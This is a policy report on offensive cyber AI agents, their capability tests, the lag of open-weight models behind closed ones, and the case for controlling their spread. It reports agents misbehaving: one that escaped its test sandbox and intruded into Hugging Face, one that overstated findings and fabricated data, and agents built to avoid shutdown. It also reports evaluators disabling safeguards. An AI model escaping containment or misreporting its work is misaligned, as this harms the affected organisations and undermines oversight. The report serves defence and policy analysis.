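# Controlling the Spread of Offensive Cyber Agents Without Weakening Defenders

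## What is an offensive cyber agent, and what spreads when one proliferates?

An offensive cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps of a computer intrusion with little or no human direction. Such systems moved from laboratory tests into real attacks in 2025. That September, the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations in technology, finance, government and critical infrastructure. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind the group. According to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation.

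Governments, AI developers and security companies must now work out how to keep these agents away from criminals and hostile states. But software companies want most of the same abilities to find flaws in their own products. A control that slows attackers can therefore slow defenders too, and how much it slows each depends on which part of the agent it acts on. An agent consists of software, hardware, money and skill, which range from almost free to copy to nearly impossible to copy.

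### How an agent differs from malware, scanners and chatbots

An agent is built around a large language model, an AI system that generates text and program code. Software called the scaffold gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) describe this loop in *When AI Agents Attack*. The model drafts a plan, selects a tool such as a web browser or a program that runs code, uses it, evaluates the result and chooses the next step. An agent can take dozens of actions in a row this way without anyone typing a new instruction.

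Ordinary malware follows instructions written in advance. A worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, follows the same steps on every computer it reaches, and so does a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This sameness helps defenders, because one software update or one recognisable signature can stop every copy at once. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that agents that adapt at each step remove this advantage.

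Defenders also relied on automated scanners long before agents existed. Some scanners compare a system with a list of known flaws. Others, called fuzzers, feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers work without information about what the code is for, which limits what they can catch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of a programme that gave selected organisations early use of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, provides an example. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

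Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* distinguishes systems that mainly assist a human operator from systems that plan and execute an operation from start to finish. A chatbot that explains a hacking technique only assists, since the person who asked still has to do the hacking. Some real cases fall between the two. In June 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team documented LAMEHUG, malware that Russian state-sponsored hackers had aimed at Ukrainian targets. It queried a language model while it ran and took its commands from the answers. LAMEHUG therefore did more than ordinary malware, but generating commands is a much smaller task than running a campaign.

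### The IAPS definition

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has proposed a stricter category for the far end of this range, the highly autonomous cyber-capable agent (HACCA). *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, defines a HACCA as an AI system that can conduct multi-stage cyber campaigns on its own at about the level of today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated attackers.

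The report sets the minimum at an operation that would occupy ten experienced hackers for several months and cost up to $1 million. This is the third level of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The scale runs from an amateur who spends a few days and up to $1,000 to a leading state that commits up to 1,000 people and $1 billion to one operation.

By definition, a HACCA must be able to keep itself running as well as break into systems. It must set up the machines it runs on, obtain computing power and money, coordinate its copies and avoid shutdown. The September 2025 campaign did not sustain itself in this way. It ran on Anthropic's own service under human operators, and Anthropic detected and disrupted it.

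Every HACCA is an offensive cyber agent, but most offensive cyber agents fall far short of being HACCAs. The broader term is more useful for controlling their spread, because attackers can do serious damage with an agent that still needs people to rent its servers. The components states are testing now are also, as Just Security points out, the building blocks of later HACCAs.

### The parts that can spread

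An attacker assembles an offensive cyber agent from parts, and may build one part, rent another and steal a third, so no single object changes hands when an agent proliferates.

Most attention usually goes to the agent's model, and specifically to its weights. These are the billions or trillions of numbers, produced by training, that hold the model's abilities. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run the model privately and modify it. The weights of a closed model stay on the machines of the developer or a licensed host, and users can only send requests and receive answers.

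| Part | Who holds it | How cheaply it copies | Whether anyone can take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of an open-weight model | Everyone who has downloaded them | For the price of a download | No; copies survive after the publisher withdraws the original |
| Weights of a closed model | The developer and its licensed hosts | Cheaply, but only after a theft or leak | No, once a copy is out |
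| Access to a hosted model | Customers, and thieves who steal their credentials | An account costs little, but every use costs money | Yes; the provider can suspend it |
| Scaffold | AI developers, security firms, hobbyists, attackers | For almost nothing; it is ordinary software | No |
| Tools and exploits | Security firms, intelligence agencies, criminals | For almost nothing, though some are costly to create | No, but software updates make many exploits useless |
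| Computing infrastructure and money | Cloud companies, chip owners, whoever pays or steals | Hardly at all; more agents need more of both | In part; companies can close accounts, and courts can order seizures |
| Human skill | Specialists in agencies, companies and gangs | Slowly, through training and hiring | No |

Model weights are much larger than typical malware. Large open-weight models take up about 150 to nearly 1,000 gigabytes, whereas the main file of the WannaCry worm took up less than four megabytes. The model therefore normally stays on the attacker's own machines or with a provider, while a much smaller program runs inside the victim's network. However, size does little to stop a determined person from copying the weights, and modifications are even easier to share. Someone who retrains an open-weight model for a particular job can sometimes share the change as a file of about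 30 megabytes, which others can add to their existing copies of the model.

Access to a hosted model is the easiest part to revoke. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that in mid-2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. In effect, this switched the models off for every customer. Providers can also vary access by user. In October 2026, Anthropic opened three tiers through which security professionals can apply for advanced cyber abilities with fewer automatic blocks. Policy writers call this differential access, which means giving some users stronger or less restricted models than others to favour defenders.

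Revoking access to a model has less effect when an attacker uses several. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a campaign whose operators used an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for the simple work of surveying targets and Anthropic's Claude for the harder steps. A provider that cuts off such a customer removes the most capable part of the agent but leaves the rest running.

The scaffold offers a much weaker point of control. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple scaffold behind thousands of Anthropic's discoveries. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, started Claude Code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. They ran many copies in parallel on different files and had a final agent check the reports. A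 competent programmer could rebuild this scaffold from the description. Elaborate scaffolds matter more for weaker models, which are the ones nobody can recall. In tests on simulated networks of many machines, smaller models with a purpose-built scaffold outperformed larger ones without it.

Tools leak too, including those that defenders make. Security professionals use Cobalt Strike, a commercial product, to simulate realistic attacks on their clients. Criminals pirated it, and its use peaked in 2021, when the security firm Mandiant saw it in 28 percent of all intrusions. The share had fallen to about 15 percent by 2022.

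Computing power differs from all of these because two people cannot use the same chip at once. The IAPS report estimates that the first HACCA might need tens to hundreds of high-end AI chips, which an attacker would have to buy, rent or hijack. Less capable agents need far fewer, and the requirement drops as models become more efficient, so computing power is probably only a temporary obstacle.

Human skill used to be the scarcest part, but some of it now comes with the model. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw in the evening and had a complete, working attack program the next morning. Skill is one form of know-how, which also includes techniques, training data, agent designs and test environments.

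The parts can partly replace one another. A better scaffold can make up for a weaker model, and a stronger model for a less skilled operator. A control on one part therefore works only while attackers have no affordable substitute for that part. Suppliers can take back only two of the parts after providing them, hosted access and computing infrastructure.

### One flaw, two uses

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could abuse. For example, hospitals, banks and phone makers might all use a program for opening image files in which a programmer made a mistake years ago, so that a file with a certain odd structure makes the program misbehave. Code that takes advantage of the flaw is an exploit, and a change that removes the flaw is a patch. Security specialists call the flaw a zero-day as long as the program's developers do not know about it.

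An agent looking for this flaw reads the source code, guesses where the program might fail, and runs the program to test the guess. The method and the cost are the same whether the person who started the agent wants to fix the program or attack its users. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost Anthropic under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

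The next step is to confirm that each flaw is real, because models also report flaws that do not exist. For errors in how a program handles memory, checking tools can do this almost automatically. When Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 proved genuine. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

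From here the work starts to divide:

| Step | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Needs it | Needs it; identical work |
| Confirm that the flaw is real | Needs it | Needs it; identical work |
| Build a working exploit | Often useful, to prove the flaw and judge its severity | Needs it |
| Write, test and distribute a patch | Needs it | No use for it |
| Break into somebody's system without permission | No use for it | Needs it |
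| Move through the network, stay hidden, steal or destroy data | No use for it, except in authorised rehearsals | Needs it |

The third row is awkward because exploits are useful to defenders as well as attackers. Epoch AI separates discovery from exploit development and observes that an attacker needs both, so letting models find flaws but forbidding them to write exploits might hinder attacks. It would also deprive defenders of good evidence that a reported flaw is real, since a working exploit provides it. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why some users of Mythos Preview saw so few false alarms. Two of the companies that tried the model, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, noted that it could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix. Even the last two rows have a lawful counterpart in penetration testing, where an organisation hires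 specialists to break into its own network. The technical work can look the same as an attack, and a model that sees only a request and some code has little means of checking whether the network's owner gave permission.

Finding and confirming a flaw are the clearest examples of dual-use tasks, which serve both attack and defence. In early 2026 a model could still be good at these tasks and bad at exploitation. Opus 4.6 found and fixed flaws well, but in several hundred attempts it turned the flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits on the same test. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made it better at patching. Developers therefore cannot count on future models being good at finding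 flaws but bad at exploiting them. Anthropic's own testers were less worried that Mythos Preview could find complex flaws than that it could turn them into the pieces of an attack and join those pieces together (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*).

Fuzzers once raised a similar fear. Attackers did use them, but open-source developers now routinely use them to protect their code. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to become standard defensive tools too, after a possibly rough transition. The precedent is encouraging but inexact, because a fuzzer stops when it finds a crash and leaves every later step to a person, while an agent can go on to develop an attack or a fix.

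The branches also meet again if the image program's developers learn of the flaw and publish a patch. The patch shows what they changed, which points attackers to the flaw on every machine that still runs the old version. Specialists call a flaw that is known but not yet widely patched an N-day. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports on a test of how fast a model can turn patches into exploits, which used to take weeks. Working from published fixes for 21 flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows, Mythos Preview had its first demonstration exploit in 31 minutes. It went on to build eight distinct exploits, the slowest in under six hours, for roughly $2,000 each.

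Installing the patch can take an organisation longer than that. Staff often have to test an update first in case it crashes something, and many updates require taking systems offline. Most cyberattacks already rely on known flaws that the victim has not yet patched. The backlog is longer among the maintainers who write the patches. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

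## How capable are these agents, and how soon do others catch up?

The most detailed public tests of offensive cyber agents come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that has measured the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. In 2024 the best models could barely complete its beginner-level tasks. By December 2026 two models could take over a hardened network in which AISI had left no known way to do so. Models that anyone can download are some months behind, and attackers already use them.

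### Tests on simulated networks

AISI gives models short exercises that each test one skill. The model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI grades the exercises by the experience a person would need, from some technical background (novice) to ten or more years in security (expert). No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73 percent of the time.

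A real intrusion combines dozens of such steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where it can observe a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish this range, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish, in two of ten attempts, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

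AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in none, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

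These networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders, little of the defensive software that companies normally run, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. But AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit, so an attacker with more money might have got further.

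AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no route planted by the designers for the model to find. Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI did not expect a model to solve it soon, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*.

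GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Although the test was small, 12 successes in 12 runs imply, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a true success rate of at least about 74 percent under the same conditions.

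Those conditions still favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model an advantage. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a customer could do with the public version, or of how the model would fare against a company whose staff respond to alarms. It does weaken the objection that agents succeed only where a test designer has left them a path. AISI admitted that it had not expected such rapid progress, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

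AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and it later found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. It was unclear at the time whether this was a new, faster trend or a single jump.

### Was the Mythos jump real?

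Some sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about exploiting flaws and about finding them.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of test problems into one index, the Cyber-ECI, and drew a trend line through the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about as high as the trend predicts for a model released seven months later, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

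Epoch AI also explained why the two models had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. Others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid a gap that appeared on harder tests.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical rose to 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to selected companies, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, so spending surged at the same time. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely.

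Epoch AI cites the security startup AISLE, which says that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Recognising a known flaw is easier than discovering it, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The modest results on curl point the same way, because earlier AI tools had already searched it thoroughly. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, and that its advantage in finding them was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

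When Mythos Preview appeared, the ability to find flaws was probably already widespread, but the ability to exploit them reliably was scarce. Estimates of how fast others catch up can therefore differ considerably depending on which ability is measured.

### Intrusions outside the laboratory

Real operations show agents working against live networks, but reports of them rarely include a success rate. People also do some of the work, and their share varies widely.

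The best-documented campaign is the one Anthropic detected in September 2025, run by a group it calls GTG-1002. According to IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, people chose the roughly 30 targets, reviewed the agent's findings and approved its next steps. They also built the scaffold, mostly from commercial or freely available components. The agent exploited ordinary weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and it sometimes overstated its findings or made up data. It did 80 to 90 percent of the work, which shows how much labour the attackers saved, but IAPS notes that the operation's impact is unknown.

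People did more in the LAMEHUG case, where the hackers prepared and deployed the malware themselves and the language model only supplied commands. In February 2026, researchers discovered that an attacker had compromised Mexican government bodies and water utilities with help from OpenAI's GPT models and Claude. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say the models enabled this breach, a much weaker claim than the one about GTG-1002. Someone still had to pick the victims and combine the two companies' models, so the case is poor evidence of autonomy, though it is good evidence that commercial models help attackers reach public services.

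In July 2026 an agent carried out an intrusion that no attacker had ordered and its testers had not planned. The agent, which ran on OpenAI models, was taking an exploit-writing test called ExploitGym. It escaped from its isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* summarises Hugging Face's own investigation, which found roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or about one every 22 seconds.

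Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of these cases were technically simple. The models often just reused passwords or keys that someone had left exposed.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds a case from August 2026, in which suspected Chinese actors reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. It says that people now generally step in only at critical decision points in such intrusions. Booz Allen is a defence contractor and also argues there for more spending on AI attack and defence, so its account deserves some caution.

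For most of 2026, these cases did not amount to a visible increase in attacks overall. By September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of newly found flaws, although the NCSC's chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

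Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used ready-made scaffolds, originally written for authorised security testing. The most prominent scaffold, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new abilities. The speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks did change. Unlike the GTG-1002 group, these attackers did not need to build a scaffold, but they still had to obtain one, connect it to a model and aim it at a target.

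The statements from early and late November are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks can multiply while most of them use old weaknesses and the many newly discovered flaws go largely unexploited. The NCSC attributed the lower costs mainly to these scaffolds in combination with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The attackers it describes therefore do not need the strongest closed model, and what they can do next depends partly on how good open-weight models become.

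### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually express the distance between open-weight and closed models as a lag in months. They test an open-weight model, look for the earliest closed model that did about as well on the same test, and subtract one release date from the other:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the earliest closed model with a similar score

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method to DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which is from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI tested the models on 70 of its short exercises and on its ranges, including The Last Ones.

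| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short exercises | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

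AISI summarised this as a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate is for the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The less capable DeepSeek model was further behind on long attacks. AISI treats its cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few and cannot always tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The testers did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

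The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full attempt at a range cost roughly $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford dozens of attempts may prefer a weak model at $1.19 to a strong one at $85. Measuring how many months open-weight models lag behind does not account for this.

Epoch AI later estimated a slightly longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI in October 2026, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. For general AI ability, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of only four months since January 2026.

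### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference comes from the choice of test. Open-weight models appear to be weakest at building exploits, which is the skill that most of the problems behind the Cyber-ECI measure. AISI's short exercises also cover other skills, such as cryptography and working out what a program does without its source code.

A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how wide that gap could be. The testers used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a given flaw, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The benchmark contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Models earn partial credit for each of 16 abilities they gain over the program, up to running arbitrary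 code.

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 percent. Partial credit makes Kimi K3 look stronger than it was. According to Forkast, it did not achieve full control on any of the 41 flaws, while most of the cyber-capable US models did so on about 20. This test was published in the same month as AISI's estimate of four to seven months, and the two give very different impressions of how close the open-weight models were.

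The lag also depends on when someone measures it, because closed models improve in jumps. After a jump, the lag grows until an open-weight model reaches the new level, then drops. As of July 2026, no open-weight model AISI had tested had matched Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight developers would match that jump as quickly as they had matched earlier, smaller advances.

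There was some reason to expect other developers to catch up. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI shares Anthropic's view that hacking ability increasingly comes from general progress, so a developer who only wants a better programming model may produce one that is also better at hacking.

A lag in months is a poor measure of how much weaker the open-weight models are, because the same lag means a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

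### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with the Mythos model that Anthropic had released in June. AISI used three ranges with better security than The Last Ones. Both models ran in the same scaffold, without internet access. AISI had disabled the safeguards of Mythos 5 and used Kimi as Moonshot provides it. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results in detail:

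| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network with antivirus software on every machine; the model starts inside and must complete 23 steps | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; reached step 20 on average | Finished 2 of 10 attempts; reached step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced: machines are patched, and the model starts outside with only a vulnerable website to attack | Finished 1 of 10 attempts | Finished none; reached step 21 at best |
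| Zero Energy: no planted route | Finished none of 12 attempts | Finished none of 12 attempts |

Kimi's three successes in ten attempts were not meaningfully better than Mythos 5's two. Three in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent, and two in ten is consistent with nearly the same range. AISI acknowledges that it cannot rule out modest differences. On Zero Energy, the models were comparable only because both failed. As in AISI's earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

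AISI also did not test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been far behind in July. The December result shows that an open-weight model had caught up with the June frontier at carrying out multi-step intrusions, but not whether it had caught up at writing difficult exploits.

Moonshot's Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI had no safeguards to get around. Another developer's model, GLM-5.2, also refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it was given by SaferAI, a nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

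Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42, not counting failed attempts. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, an attacker would spend around $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Even $420 is far less than a skilled person would charge for the same work. However, these prices are for using the model over the internet, and running it privately takes powerful hardware. The weights of the earlier Kimi K3 alone take up 1.5 terabytes, so mainly organisations with large computing facilities can run it, although some developers have done so on clusters of consumer graphics cards.

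Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held. But the lag could also be counted from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it rated only modestly below Mythos 5. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on the new ranges, the lag was about seven months, ending with the publication of Kimi's weights in November. On either count, open-weight developers took close to their usual time to reproduce one of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen.

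By then, OpenAI's newest models had moved the frontier again by solving Zero Energy. The NCSC expects that during 2027, open-weight models will match the best closed models of late 2026, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). A lag of four to seven months would mean they catch up in the first half of 2027, if open-weight developers can match the latest jump as quickly as they matched the last one.

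## Why control their spread, and how could control backfire?

Open-weight models have so far matched the best closed models within months, so controls on offensive cyber agents will probably delay their spread rather than prevent it. Supporters think the delay is worthwhile because it gives defenders time to prepare. Critics reply that the controls take good tools away from defenders while attackers find substitutes. Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as where attackers get their models and what defenders do with extra time.

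### The argument for delay

The argument for control has three premises:

1. Skilled attackers are scarce, and agents remove the shortage.
2. Agents let one group attack many targets at once.
3. Nobody can recall an agent once other people have copied it.

Supporters argue that even an imperfect delay prevents harm, because some attacks will not happen in the meantime and some targets will be better protected by the time attackers get the agent.

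Terrorist groups have carried out few cyberattacks. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) suggests that this may be because they lack expertise that better AI could supply. While the evidence is unclear, governments have reason to be cautious because they cannot undo a release that turns out to be dangerous. If they restrict a model too tightly, they can relax the rule a month later.

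The conclusion also assumes that defenders will use the extra time and that the control will slow them less than it slows attackers. Most objections to control target one of these assumptions.

Delay is also only one of four layers in a scheme that IAPS proposed for countering HACCAs, which works equally well for less capable agents:

| Layer | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Slow the spread of agents and their parts to attackers | Protecting model weights from theft; differential access |
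| Defend | Leave attackers fewer weaknesses | Finding and patching flaws automatically; writing safer code |
| Detect | Notice agents at work | Sharing signs of agent activity between organisations; setting up decoy systems |
| Disrupt | Stop operations already under way | Cutting off an attacker's computing power, money or network connections |

IAPS deliberately calls for delaying the spread of offensive cyber abilities. It considered denying them to most of the world permanently, but judged that this would be too hard to enforce and would prevent too many beneficial uses. The layers of defense also depend on one another. Delay gives defenders time to patch, and a cloud company can close an attacker's account only after someone has detected the attack. If nobody invests in the other layers, delay merely postpones the same attacks.

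### Do the premises hold?

Agents have reduced the shortage of skilled attackers but have not ended it. The best evidence comes from records that attackers left behind while using AI programming tools, which Cisco's threat research team, Talos, collected. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Talos, 2026) describes one user who knew little about programming but got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic. This person seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions but struggled to keep the software working. Skilled users built highly effective attack platforms and collected zero-days to sell or disclose. Talos concluded that a user's existing skill largely determines what AI lets them do.

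This fits poorly with Anthropic's report that engineers without security training obtained a working exploit overnight. But those engineers used Mythos Preview, which few attackers could have had, so the shortage of skill may shrink further as models of that quality spread.

The claim about scale has more support. Attackers used CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool for penetration testing, to run 44 agents in operations against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a wider move from simple prompting to scaffolds that run several agents autonomously. One of these systems, acting without any human input, exploited flaws that already had patches, according to Markovic's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*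 (2026).

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of reported attacks, lists 177 attacks involving AI between January and mid-November 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025. The AI itself did attack work in 79 of the 2026 cases (45 percent) and 13 of the 2025 cases (16 percent). But of the 289 cases since 2023, the AI ran the attack on its own in only 25 and merely assisted a person in 197. The database counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from greater attention to AI.

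Two attempts to withdraw scaffolds show how hard they are to recall. After Artex disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, researchers found 8,427 Artex control consoles exposed on the internet. Of these, 7,596, or about 90 percent, had first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). The researchers counted internet addresses, so they may have counted some users twice, and some users may have been legitimate testers. The security company ThreatBook discontinued CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), but independent copies remain available. Hosted models are different because a provider can still switch them off.

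Some writers worry about agents that copy themselves. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) points out that a robot weapon that escapes its operators eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, whereas a software agent could keep replicating. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Matt Tait, a former specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, sees no chance that Anthropic's most capable models could run in the wild, because they need machines that are in effect supercomputers and exist almost only in data centres. Tait's objection is weaker for models that hobbyists can already run on consumer graphics cards. In any case, the argument for delay does not depend on agents copying themselves, because people can copy them.

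### Which attackers could a control bind?

Lohn uses a standard list of six types of attacker. Their resources suggest how far a control on agents could hold each of them back:

| Attacker | Typical resources | Likely effect of a control |
|---|---|---|
| Thrill seekers | Little skill; publicly available tools | Delays them until a free model and scaffold can do the job |
| Political activists | Little money or skill | Much the same |
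| Terrorist groups | Sometimes well funded, but historically unskilled | Could delay them considerably if providers in rival countries also refuse them |
| Criminal groups | Some are large and skilled | Raises their costs, but they can buy stolen access or run open-weight models |
| States | Large teams, secret tools and their own infrastructure | Slows those without strong AI industries; hardly affects the leaders |
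| Insiders | Existing access to the victim's systems | Little, since they need less skill to do damage |

Controls therefore work best against the attackers who are usually least dangerous. They could still prevent serious harm, because a capable agent might make an unskilled group dangerous. The most important uncertainty is how well controls would work against criminal groups. The NCSC's findings suggest that criminals refused by one provider may just go elsewhere.

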